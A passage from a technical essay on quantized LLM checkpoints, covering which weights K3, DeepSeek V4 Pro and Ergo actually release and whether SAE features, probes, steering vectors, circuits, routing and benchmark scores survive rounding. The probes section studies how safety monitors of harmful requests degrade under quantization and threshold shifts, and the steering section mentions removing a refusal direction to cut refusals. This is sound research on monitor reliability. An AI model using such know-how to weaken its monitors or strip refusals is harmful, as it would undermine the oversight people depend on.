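In the example, the model runs with −0.1875 while the master copy holds −0.17. Small updates can push the master copy towards zero for many steps without changing the model. Once the master copy passes −0.156, halfway between two available values, the rounded weight jumps to −0.125.

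During this stage the loss depends only on the rounded weights. The master copy's extra digits record how close each weight is to rounding to a different value, but the model never runs with them. The four-bit file is therefore the model DeepSeek optimized, rather than a damaged version of the master copy. Running the master copy directly would give a slightly different model.

DeepSeek also used the real four-bit weights to generate answers during reinforcement learning (RL), so that the model's behaviour matched the deployed service. The rewarded answers therefore came from the version that DeepSeek published. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) compared BF16 with five low-precision RL setups on a smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the reward curves nearly coincided. Models with similar average rewards can still differ internally.

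QAT covered only the later part of training for both K3 and V4 Pro. According to K3's model card, Moonshot AI started QAT at supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, so the pretrained model existed in some other format, which is not given in the card. The released file mixes packed four-bit experts with BF16 matrices. These details don't fit either claim made by one participant in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, who first insisted that K3's weights were BF16 and then, after a correction, that they had never existed in 16 bits. The mix of formats may explain the first mistake.

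### Four versions under one name

A paper that says "DeepSeek V4 Pro" could mean any of four things.

| Version | Its weights compared with the release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | Identical | DeepSeek's own files |
| Exact upcast | Same values in a larger format | The MXFP4 experts rewritten in BF16 |
| Higher-precision version from the developer | Different values, with more digits | The unpublished master copy |
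| Requantization by someone else | Usually different values | NVIDIA's NVFP4 copy |

An upcast from MXFP4 to BF16 is exact because multiplying an FP4 value by a power of two changes only its exponent, and BF16 can represent the result. The common BF16 copies of DeepSeek-V3 are slightly inexact because that model uses 32-bit scale factors. The product of such a factor and an FP8 value usually has more digits than BF16 can hold, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 avoids this by using power-of-two factors.

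Whether a higher-precision version deserves more trust depends on how it was made. NVIDIA finished its Nemotron 3 Ultra model first, then used its quantization software to make an NVFP4 version. It publishes both, and the BF16 version is the original. With V4 Pro, the lower-precision version is the original, and the higher-precision version is derived from it.

NVIDIA's NVFP4 copy of the official V4 Pro changes the model's arithmetic as well as its storage format. It rounds both the weights and the activations of the MoE layers to NVFP4, a four-bit format, whereas DeepSeek's design multiplies four-bit weights by eight-bit activations. DeepSeek never trained the model with activations this coarse. NVIDIA calibrated the copy on news articles and general conversations, presumably to choose the scale factors, so those factors might fit very different text less well.

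Since V4 Pro's experts already use four bits, such a copy saves no memory. Canada Quant (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro · NVFP4-FP8 · MTP*, reports that its NVFP4 conversion is about 6% larger than the original, as expected with twice as many scale factors. The conversion ran 7% to 37% faster in tokens per second on eight B300s, although the two versions also used different expert kernels.

Converting MXFP4 weights to NVFP4 can be exact in principle. Each block of 32 becomes two blocks of 16, and both can keep the old scale factor and four-bit values. But Canada Quant describes its conversion as not strictly lossless, because some of the original scale factors lie outside the range that NVFP4 can express exactly. In a sample of 192 matrices, the correlation with the original weights ranged from 0.997 to 1.0. A correlation of 0.997 corresponds to an error of almost 8% of the weights' typical size.

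The format's name doesn't identify the weights. AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-MXFP4* has the same format name as DeepSeek's release, but AMD also quantized the shared experts, which DeepSeek left in FP8. AMD's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B Quark MXFP4* starts from an FP8 version of the Qwen model, so if that version was rounded after training, the weights were rounded twice.

Labels for the baseline are just as imprecise. NVIDIA correctly lists V4 Pro in its model catalogue as having FP4 experts and other parameters in FP8, but labels DeepSeek's version "FP8" in the comparison table for NVIDIA's copy. AMD's *DeepSeek V4 Pro NVFP4* calls its baseline "BF16". This may refer to an upcast, or AMD may have used the usual term for an unquantized model. Readers could easily conclude that a 16-bit original of V4 Pro was published, but none was.

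### Why an upcast can change the output

Converting the weights to a higher-precision format adds no information to them, but a model's output also depends on the precision of its activations, which usually changes with the weights' format.

K3 uses MXFP8 activations in training, so its experts receive rounded inputs. Suppose two of these inputs are 1.30 and 0.70, and the corresponding weights are 0.375 and −0.1875 from the example above. FP8 rounds the inputs to 1.25 and 0.6875, and the sum of the two products is 0.340. BF16 changes the inputs by less than 0.3%, and the sum is 0.355, about 4% more, although the weights are the same.

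A real matrix multiplication adds thousands of such products, and the errors partly cancel. The remaining error passes to the next layer, where it can change which expert the router selects. The BF16 result is closer to the exact, unrounded value, although the rounded result is closer to what the model computed in training. There is no good reason to assume that removing the rounding makes the model better or worse. The safest description of an upcast run is "the released weights with 16-bit activations".

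The problem almost disappears for a release that quantizes only the weights. vLLM's AMD commands run K2.6 with INT4 weights and 16-bit activations, and upcasting the weights would leave the activation format unchanged. The remaining differences come from rounding the scaled weights and adding numbers in a different order.

The indexer in V4's sparse attention is another source of differences. DeepSeek rounds the indexer's queries and keys to FP4 and its scores to BF16. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, rounding the scores preserves 99.7% of the selected entries. At 1,024 selections per token, about three entries differ in each layer that uses the indexer. Research software that computes the indexer in full precision may therefore select slightly different parts of a long text than the released model does.

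### What older GPUs do with formats they can't compute in

A GPU can store weights in any format, since the files are just bytes, but its fast matrix units can only multiply numbers in certain formats. When those units don't support a format, the software can work around this in several ways, some of which change the weights.

H100s and H200s expand K3's four-bit weights during computation and use 16-bit activations, so a researcher who runs K3 on them gets the same arithmetic as from an upcast copy without converting the files. The software can also expand the whole model to BF16 while loading it, which gives essentially the same numbers but takes almost four times the memory for the experts.

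V4 is a third case, because the model trained with an upcast of its weights. During training, DeepSeek expanded the rounded expert weights to FP8 and used its existing FP8 software to multiply them. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that this step is lossless as long as the scale factors within one FP8 block don't differ too much. For the standard FP8 format, the limit works out to a factor of 16,384, and DeepSeek checked that its weights meet the condition. The H100 and H200 can multiply FP8 numbers, so they could in principle reproduce the arithmetic of V4's training quite closely, using about twice the memory for the experts.

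Requantizing while loading is riskier. AMD's MI350X and MI355X support MXFP4 but not NVFP4, and AMD added a function to SGLang that converts NVFP4 checkpoints to MXFP4 as they load. This avoids a slow BF16 run but generally changes the weight values again. In the example above, a weight of 0.400 in the NVFP4 column would become 0.375. The researcher's log would still list the NVFP4 checkpoint, although the weights in memory no longer match it.

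Two groups can follow the same recipe and still study different weights because they have different GPUs. NVIDIA's recipe for the preview of V4 Pro downloads NVIDIA's NVFP4 copy for B200s but DeepSeek's checkpoint for H200s. Its recipe for the official version uses DeepSeek's files on both GB200s and H200s.

### Amazon's three versions of Ergo

Amazon published Ergo in MXFP4, MXFP8 and BF16. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, MXFP4 is the default. Amazon therefore expects most people to run that version, but it isn't necessarily the original. Amazon's announcement, reprinted by eTeknix, describes the training in some detail but doesn't explain how the three versions relate or which one produced the benchmark results.

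The released files have at least three plausible histories. Amazon may have trained Ergo in BF16 and rounded it twice afterwards, in which case the BF16 file is the original. It may have finished the model with QAT in MXFP4 and published the other two as upcasts for hardware and software that need them. Or the BF16 file may be the master copy from QAT, in which case it has more digits than the MXFP4 version but isn't the model that Amazon optimized. File sizes can't distinguish these cases, because an upcast takes as much space as an original.

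A researcher can narrow down the answer by checking one expert matrix from the BF16 version, divided into the same blocks of 32 that the MXFP4 version uses. If the BF16 version is an upcast of the MXFP4 one, every weight in a block is one of FP4's 15 distinct values times a shared power of two. Ordinary BF16 weights would almost never fit that pattern. If the weights don't fit, the researcher can round the matrix to MXFP4 and compare it with Amazon's file. An exact match would show that the MXFP4 version is a plain rounding of the BF16 one, but only Amazon can say whether it trained with that rounding, because a master copy from such training would match too.

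Amazon's announcement doesn't say which version of Ergo's weights was tested, and this affects how to read the results. Amazon reports a loss of 0.1559 nats per byte for Ergo's base model on unpublished code, compared with 0.1564 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. (Lower is better, and a nat is a unit of information.) The gap is about 0.3%, small enough that the numerical precision of either model's weights could matter. Amazon also reports that Ergo refuses harmful requests and asks before dangerous actions. Someone who finds a different refusal rate in the MXFP4 download can't tell from the announcement whether Amazon tested the same version.

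### Which version suits which claim

When a developer publishes only one finished version, that checkpoint is the best default for nearly all research. For K3 and V4 Pro, it contains the weights that QAT optimized, and anyone can download it. But "the model" can mean the version the developer trained, the version evaluated in the developer's report, or the version people run, and which one a researcher needs depends on the claim.

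Research on what a model learned, such as which features it represents or how it computes an answer, should use the version that was trained. For K3, this means the MXFP4 weights with MXFP8 activations. SGLang's *MiniMax M3* guide lists NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and AMD's MI350X and MI355X as running MXFP8 natively. Results from H200s can still be informative, but a paper should state that they come from the same weights with different activations.

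Comparisons between a base model and its finished version need more care. DeepSeek's model card, as reposted by FriendliAI, lists V4 Pro's base model in FP8 and the finished model in a mix of FP4 and FP8. If a feature appears only in the finished model, post-training may have created it, or the coarser rounding may have changed how it shows up. Rounding the base model's experts to MXFP4 as a control would help separate these explanations, although the base model was not trained to tolerate that rounding.

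To reproduce a published score, a researcher needs the version that was evaluated, but developers often don't make clear which one it was. For each K3 benchmark, Moonshot AI reports the temperature, reasoning effort and agent software, but not the precision. *DeepSeek-V4* gives similar details and also omits the precision. Because DeepSeek used the real FP4 weights for sampling in RL, it probably used them for the benchmarks too. A failed replication should count as weaker evidence when the researcher had to infer the version in this way.

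Claims about risks to users depend on the version people run, which may be a requantized copy or a service whose precision nobody outside the company knows. A low refusal rate in DeepSeek's checkpoint is evidence about DeepSeek's training. A researcher should test NVIDIA's copy before applying that result to the people who use it, because NVIDIA's copy rounds activations more coarsely. Ergo on Amazon's Bedrock service should also be tested separately, because the model runs there on Amazon's own chips.

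A paper can prevent most of the confusion by giving the repository's full name, the revision identifier that Hugging Face assigns to each update, the activation format and the type of GPU. The revision matters even for official files. NVIDIA warns that the August version of V4 Pro is a different checkpoint from the earlier one and that the two must not share a download folder.

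## Whether quantization preserves interpretability findings

Even when a study names the exact weights it examined, its findings may not hold for a quantized copy. Some researchers quantize a model to fit it on fewer GPUs and hope that their findings also apply to the released model. Others train a probe on the original and use it to monitor a quantized copy. Whether either approach works depends on which of three questions the researchers are asking.

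| Question | Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does an old tool still work? | Apply a probe, SAE or steering vector from the original to the copy without changing it | Reusing the tool |
| Does a new tool find the same thing? | Train the tool again on the copy and compare the two versions | Studying the copy in place of the original |
| Is the causal effect the same? | Make the same change to the activations of both models and compare the outputs | Claims about how the model produces its answers |

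Different tests of whether a finding survives quantization can disagree. If rounding rotates the direction that represents a concept, a probe trained on the original model may fail while one trained on the quantized model works well. The new probe can also succeed even though the quantized model relies less on the information, which only an intervention would reveal.

### How rounding errors reach the activations

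The simplest method is round-to-nearest (RTN). For each row of a weight matrix, the software sets a step size $s$ from the largest weight and rounds every weight $w_i$ to a multiple of it. With $b$ bits,

$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = s \cdot \text{round}(w_i / s)$$

If the largest weight in a row is 0.70, the step between representable values is 0.0055 in INT8 and 0.10 in INT4. A weight of 0.04 therefore rounds to 0.039 in INT8 and to 0 in INT4. Removing a bit roughly doubles the rounding error. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured an average weight error of 1.2% at eight bits, 4.9% at six and 21% at four.

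A layer multiplies its weights by its input $x$, so an error $E$ in the weights adds $Ex$ to the output. The next layer receives this slightly wrong vector and adds an error of its own. If $\delta_\ell$ is the error in the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then for small errors

$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx \delta_\ell + J_\ell\,\delta_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$$

Here $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the new error from the layer's own rounded weights, and $J_\ell$ describes how the layer's output responds to a small change in its input. Early errors therefore stay in the stream, and later layers can amplify or dampen them. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantized only the first four of the 16 layers in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small MoE model. This caused 91% of the loss in prediction quality that they measured after quantizing all 16.

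RTN rounds weights without considering the activations they will be multiplied by. GPTQ and AWQ use activations from a set of sample texts, called the calibration data. GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet, so that the layer's output on the sample texts changes as little as possible. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply typically large inputs, and it scales those inputs down to compensate. Both methods usually do better than RTN at four bits. NF4, a format that many of the studies below use, needs no calibration data. Its 16 values are spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights.

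### SAE features in a quantized model

Duan tested whether SAE features survive quantization in two small models with published SAEs, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs take as input the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia and layer 12 of Gemma. Duan ran each original model and its quantized versions on the same text, 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma, and passed the activations through that model's unchanged SAE.

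For each feature this gives two series of numbers, $x_t$ from the original and $y_t$ from the quantized model, with one value per token. Duan scored the feature by the correlation between them, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

A feature counts as surviving if $c$ is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. The percentages cover only active features, those that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original. Pythia had 5,688 of these and Gemma had 7,144. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

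| Precision | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: features damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

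At INT8, nearly all features survive. At INT6, about half of Gemma's features fall below the threshold for survival, but none is damaged. A feature that has a correlation of 0.7 with the original still fires on many of the same tokens, though an explanation written for the original would fit it less well.

Duan's main conclusion is that perplexity can miss such changes. In the INT7 version of Gemma, perplexity improved even though 18.7% of the active features had degraded. On a second perplexity measurement, which gives the model more context, even the INT6 version scored 3.5% better than the original.

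The Gemma result is less reliable than it looks. The unquantized Gemma had a perplexity of 459 by the main method and 46 by the other, while Pythia, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, had 68 by the main method. Something in the setup probably impaired Gemma, perhaps a missing start-of-text token, to which Gemma models are sensitive. Its improvement under INT7 is therefore weak evidence that INT7 would look harmless in a model that was working properly. The features came from the same kind of run, so they may be affected too. In Pythia, INT7 raised perplexity by only 2.3% while 13.7% of the features degraded, which supports a milder version of the claim.

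The survival rates also depend on the cut-off of 0.9. For Pythia at INT6, a cut-off of 0.8 would raise survival from 62% to 80%, and 0.95 would lower it to 44%. The measurement was stable. Comparing the original with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature, and using other text samples changed the INT6 figure by only about two percentage points.

Duan also repeated the Pythia test at layer 2, where 99.95% of the features survived INT6, compared with 62% at layer 4. This is consistent with errors building up from layer to layer, although the two layers also have different SAEs. A survival rate therefore applies only to the layer where it was measured, and Gemma was tested at only one layer.

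The INT4 row is a poor guide to the four-bit copies people use. Duan's RTN gives each row of a matrix a single step size and raised Gemma's perplexity by 46%. Sakthivel and colleagues used NF4 on OLMoE, and the loss they report corresponds to a perplexity rise of about 9%. A good four-bit copy of Gemma would very likely keep more than 12% of the features, but Duan tested neither GPTQ nor AWQ in this experiment.

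### Why strong features survive

Features with a high peak activation (the largest value a feature reaches on any token) survived far more often. Duan divided each model's features into quarters by peak activation. At INT6, survival rose from 13% in the weakest quarter to 96% in the strongest for Pythia, and from 5% to 92% for Gemma.

A simple model of noise explains most of this. Suppose quantization adds random noise to a feature's activation, with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and the feature's own activation varies with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The expected correlation is then

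$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma_n/\sigma_x)^2}}$$

For $c$ to exceed 0.9, the noise must be less than 48% of the feature's own variation. A feature that reaches high values usually varies a lot, so the same amount of noise affects it less. The largest values also affect a correlation most, so a strong feature can have a high $c$ even if its weak activations change considerably.

Duan used four statistics of the original model to predict which features would survive INT6. Given a random surviving feature and a random non-surviving one, the prediction ranked the surviving feature higher 92% of the time for Pythia and 97% for Gemma. Researchers can therefore identify the features likely to be lost before quantizing. Rare features survived as well as common ones of similar strength, if not better.

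All these numbers come from an SAE trained on the original model. If quantization only rotated a feature's direction slightly, that SAE would detect the feature less accurately, and the feature would be counted as degraded even though the quantized model might represent the same concept just as clearly. Testing for this requires an SAE trained on the quantized model.

### Retrained SAEs and pruned models

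The closest such experiments use pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Duan compared pruning with INT6 rounding at similar perplexity and found that both harm largely the same features. The correlation between their rankings of features by damage was 0.98 in both models. Studies of pruning are therefore relevant to quantization, but only indirectly.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 80 SAEs on original and pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). After Wanda, a pruning method that uses calibration data, removed 30% of the weights, 67% of the features in Gemma 3 1B and 79% of those in Gemma 2 2B had a match in the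 pruned model's SAE.

But two SAEs trained on the *same* model with different random seeds matched on only 1% to 4% of their features. The comparisons between original and pruned models apparently used the same seed for both, which probably explains much of the agreement. An SAE trained on a quantized model with a new seed will therefore have mostly different features, even if quantization has changed nothing. To judge whether quantization contributed to a mismatch, a researcher first needs to compare two SAEs trained on the original model with different seeds.

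Borobia and colleagues also applied Google's existing SAEs to the pruned models. On Gemma 3 1B with half of its weights removed by Wanda, the SAE left only 2.4% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% on the original model. They conclude that researchers can keep using such SAEs. But that pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it barely worked as a language model. An SAE can evidently reconstruct a broken model's activations almost perfectly, so low reconstruction error alone is not a reason to trust findings based on it.

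Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, likewise found that SAEs trained on the original model did almost as well on a pruned model as SAEs trained on the pruned model itself. They studied GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B using a broader set of tests, including whether a feature isolates a single concept. They mention quantization as another form of compression, but their experiments cover only pruning.

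Borobia and colleagues then tested causal effects by switching off, one at a time, the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned models and the 100 that matched worst. The change in output differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups. They conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its importance. However, the method may have hidden a real difference. Each test replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, and these SAEs missed more than a third of the variance. This reconstruction error is common to all the tests and could account for most of the measured change.

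### Old probes on quantized models

Probes did much better under quantization than SAE features. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the unquantized, instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to quantized copies. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan measured them by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

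| Quantization method | Models | Median change in AUC | Tests with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | Both | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Qwen only | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | Qwen only | −0.006 | 0.8% |

In all 840 tests on quantized models, the probe's AUC stayed at or above 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable probe. Fine-tuning degraded probes much more, lowering AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of tests. Probes retrained on a sample of the fine-tuned models recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the information was still present but the direction representing it had changed.

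The probe results are compatible with the SAE results. A probe for harmful requests relies on a large difference between two groups of prompts, whereas an SAE has thousands of features, many of them weak. A probe can also rank examples correctly with activations that are only 80% correlated with the originals. The probe tests also used less aggressive rounding, with established quantization methods at four bits or more.

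AUC can't detect every failure, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If quantization raised every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag many harmless prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, constructed this case with artificial data, and accuracy fell from 74% to 55% while AUC stayed at 0.804. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney weakened the signal instead, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. How often real quantization causes either problem is unknown, so anyone who reuses a probe with its old threshold should check the scores as well as the AUC.

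### Steering vectors and their effects

Researchers often make a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for one set of prompts, such as harmless requests, from the average for another, such as harmful requests. They can repeat this on the quantized model and compare the two vectors. In *Steering Under Compression* (2026), the cosine similarity with the original vector was 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. Among the NF4 vectors, Llama's were the least similar to the originals, at 0.945 to 0.962, and Gemma's were the most similar.

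These values sound high, but two estimates of the same direction differ even without quantization if they come from different prompts. Varshney gives a formula for how closely they should agree. With $n$ prompts of each kind, divided into two halves, the expected cosine between the vectors from the two halves is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

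where $d$ is the width of the activation vector and $\rho$ the distance between the two averages, in units of the standard deviation within each set. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, $d$ is 1,536 and $\rho$ was about 61 at the layer with the clearest separation. With 89 prompts of each kind, $\kappa$ is 218 and the expected cosine 0.982.

Varshney then measured the refusal direction in simulated quantized copies of this model. The INT8 direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, showing no sign of movement. The INT4 direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions computed from two halves of the prompts in the INT4 model had a cosine of 0.980 ± 0.005 with each other, so the direction turned by more than the choice of prompts would explain. An earlier paper reports a cosine of 0.996 for the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B, but it doesn't give the number of prompts, so we can't tell whether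 that direction moved.

Steering can still work when quantization changes a vector's direction. A vector with a cosine of 0.945 to the original has 94.5% of its length along the original direction, so most of the intended push remains. The experiments in *One Vector or Many?* (2026) support this for a more elaborate kind of steering that reduces toxic text in Gemma and Granite models. NF4 quantization shifted the average push two to four times as much as refitting on the original model would, but the steering still worked, even when it was fitted on the original model and applied to the quantized one. On quantized Gemma, it left 29% to 46% less toxicity than ordinary steering vectors did, compared with 39% less on the original.

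This is the best evidence here on causal effects under quantization, and it concerns one behaviour. Varshney also tested steering at several precisions, generating 45,000 answers, but withheld the refusal rates because a simple text match had labelled the refusals and nobody had checked the labels by hand. Varshney still considers two observations reliable. Removing the refusal direction greatly reduced refusals at every precision. Adding the direction in proportion to the size of the activation made the model refuse nearly all harmless requests at one strength, but none at four times that strength. Neither shows whether steering works better at one precision than at another.

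### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of attention heads, feed-forward blocks and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Automated methods find circuits by patching activations at one connection after another and keeping the connections that affect the output. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of components, which gives researchers a reason to run the model at lower precision. *PAHQ* (2025) argues that ordinary quantization does not preserve a model's internal mechanisms well enough to find circuits, and proposes mixing precisions instead.

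If a search finds different circuits in a quantized model and its original, quantization may not be the cause. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five unquantized Pythia models, all for copying a sequence of tokens. The circuits performed the same computation through different connections, and even repeated searches on similar inputs found different connections. A better test is to check whether the components of the original model's circuit still produce the behaviour in the quantized model.

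A related idea is that the damage from quantization is in the circuits for particular tasks. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) describes a causal test of this on up to nine models. The researchers quantize a model to four bits, raise one layer to eight, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. The subtitle's recommendation to use the next bit "globally" suggests that they did not find the damage concentrated in a few places. Comparisons of attribution scores, which estimate each component's contribution to an output, seem to be rarer still. Most of these scores require gradients, which software for quantized models often can't compute through the rounded weights.

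### Changes in expert routing

In an MoE model, rounding can also change which experts process a token. If the router selects eight experts and the eighth and ninth have nearly equal scores, a slight error can swap them. Sakthivel and colleagues recorded which experts three MoE models selected at full precision, INT8 and INT4.

| Model | Experts selected per layer | Changed under INT8 | Changed under INT4 |
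|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 16 billion parameters | 6 of 64 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, 7 billion | 8 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | 8 of 128 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

These are averages per token and layer. OLMoE makes 128 expert selections per token across its 16 layers, and INT4 changes about eight of them. The quantization software didn't recognize DeepSeek's router and left it at full precision, which may partly explain that model's lower numbers.

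To test whether the swaps matter, Sakthivel and colleagues ran the full-precision OLMoE using the experts the INT4 version had chosen. This reproduced only 2.7% of INT4's loss in prediction quality. Nearly all the swaps happened around the eighth and ninth places in the router's ranking, where the two experts seem almost interchangeable. Keeping the router at full precision reduced swaps by 20% but made the predictions slightly worse.

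Other work treats routing as more important. *EAQuant* (2025) and *Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) present quantization methods designed to keep the router's choices stable. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that a 3-bit model's predictions improved significantly when it used the original model's routing. Two differences between this replay experiment and the one by Sakthivel and colleagues could explain the disagreement. Three bits cause larger errors than four, so more important experts may change places. The *EAC-MoE* test also copied the scores that determine how much each expert contributes, while Sakthivel and colleagues describe copying only the selection of experts.

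Even harmless swaps matter to someone who studies individual experts. If a paper claims that an expert handles legal text, its evidence is the set of tokens routed to that expert, and quantization can change which borderline tokens are included. Claims about an expert that usually ranks near the top are safer than claims about one that is often selected last.

Sakthivel and colleagues also found that the quantization library bitsandbytes skips the experts in MoE models loaded with version 5 or later of the Transformers library, which packs all of a layer's experts into one large block of weights. Because bitsandbytes raises no error, a researcher can load a "quantized" model in which only the attention layers are quantized, and mistake its results for evidence that quantization has little effect. Memory use after loading shows whether this has happened.

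### What is known above 100 billion parameters

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether quantization preserves interpretability findings in models the size of Llama 3.1 405B or Kimi K3. The SAE experiments stop at 2 billion parameters, the probe tests at 7 billion and the routing measurements at 30 billion.

Extrapolation is risky because some differences between the models could make quantization errors matter more and others could make them matter less. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, compared with 26 in Gemma-2-2B, so errors can build up over more layers. But its activation vectors are much wider, and random errors in many components can partly cancel when a probe adds them up. In the three MoE models, routing changed most in the one with the most experts per layer. K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, a smaller fraction than any of the three, so its routing may be more sensitive to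 quantization.

The newest models also lack the 16-bit original that these studies compared with a rounded copy. Moonshot AI released K3 with four-bit experts that it had trained with the rounding in place. Duan's low survival rate at INT4 is therefore not evidence against findings from the released checkpoint. The relevant comparison for K3 is between that checkpoint and a coarser copy, such as QuantTrio's 2.5-bit one, but none of these experiments went below three bits.

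Llama 3.1 405B would be the easiest model on which to fill the gap. A node of eight H200s can hold either the BF16 original or Meta's FP8 version, so a group could train probes and steering vectors on the original and test them on the FP8 version. Results from small models suggest that most findings would carry over at eight bits. A four-bit copy would be a more informative test because the small-model evidence is mixed at that precision, where probes barely change but most SAE features don't survive.

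## Whether quantized models give the same evaluation results

There is better evidence on how quantization affects a model's answers than on how it affects its internals, because researchers have compared original and quantized versions of models with more than 400 billion parameters. Four-bit versions usually have average scores close to the original's. It is less certain that they get the same questions right, or that rare failures stay rare.

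### Llama 3.1 405B

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) compared the BF16 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B with three quantized versions of each. The FP8 and INT8 versions round both weights and activations to eight bits. The INT4 version rounds only the weights, using GPTQ. The table gives the results for the 405B model.

| Test | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
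|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven older benchmarks | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Average of six harder benchmarks | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |
| Arena-Hard (chat prompts, judged by another model) | 67.4 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 85.1 |

FP8 stays within half a point of BF16 on all four rows. INT4's largest drop is on HumanEval, but the 1.7 points amount to about three of the benchmark's 164 problems. INT8 scores lower than INT4 on three of the four rows despite having more bits, probably because integer formats suit weights better than activations.

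Quantizing to the same format doesn't always give these results. An earlier study found that the INT8 version of the 405B model scored 10 points below the FP8 version on the harder benchmarks. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points by tuning the conversion. Most of these researchers work at Red Hat, which publishes quantized models and so benefits from good scores.

The quantized 70B and 405B models got similar scores to the originals, with answers that were mostly different but of about the same quality. With random sampling turned off, their answers had an average word overlap of 0.7 with the originals' answers, on a scale where 1 means the same words.

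### DeepSeek's models at four, three and two bits

*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests three 671-billion-parameter models: DeepSeek-V3, its update V3-0324, and the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek released these models in FP8, so FP8 is the reference. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

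| Version | Average bits per parameter | R1 | V3 | V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, through a commercial service | 8 | 83.5 | 70.1 | 76.7 |
| Standard 4-bit | 4.8 | 82.7 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| Standard 3-bit | 3.8 | 81.4 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| 3-bit, with more bits for selected layers | 3.6 | 83.0 | 70.5 | 76.4 |
| Standard 2-bit | 2.9 | – | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| 2-bit from Unsloth, with more bits for selected layers | 2.7 | 82.6 | – | – |

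The four-bit version of R1 takes 377 GB, so it fits on one node of eight H100s, unlike the FP8 version. At three bits, no model lost more than about two points on average. The standard two-bit versions did much worse. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, V3's score fell from 38% to 15% and V3-0324's from 58% to 31%.

R1 lost less than one point at two bits, but it was quantized with a different method from the two V3 models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method. The three-bit rows suggest the choice of layers matters, since the version with slightly fewer bits did better on all three models.

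The FP8 scores came from commercial services, whose software and precision the researchers did not control. On GPQA, a test of 198 difficult science questions, V3 scored 52.2% through Tencent's service, while DeepSeek reports 59.1%. The local four-bit copy scored 52.0%, so the gap between Tencent's score and DeepSeek's probably comes from how the researchers ran the test. That gap is much larger than any effect of four-bit rounding on GPQA, which is a good reason to test the original and the copy the same way.

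### Long chains of reasoning

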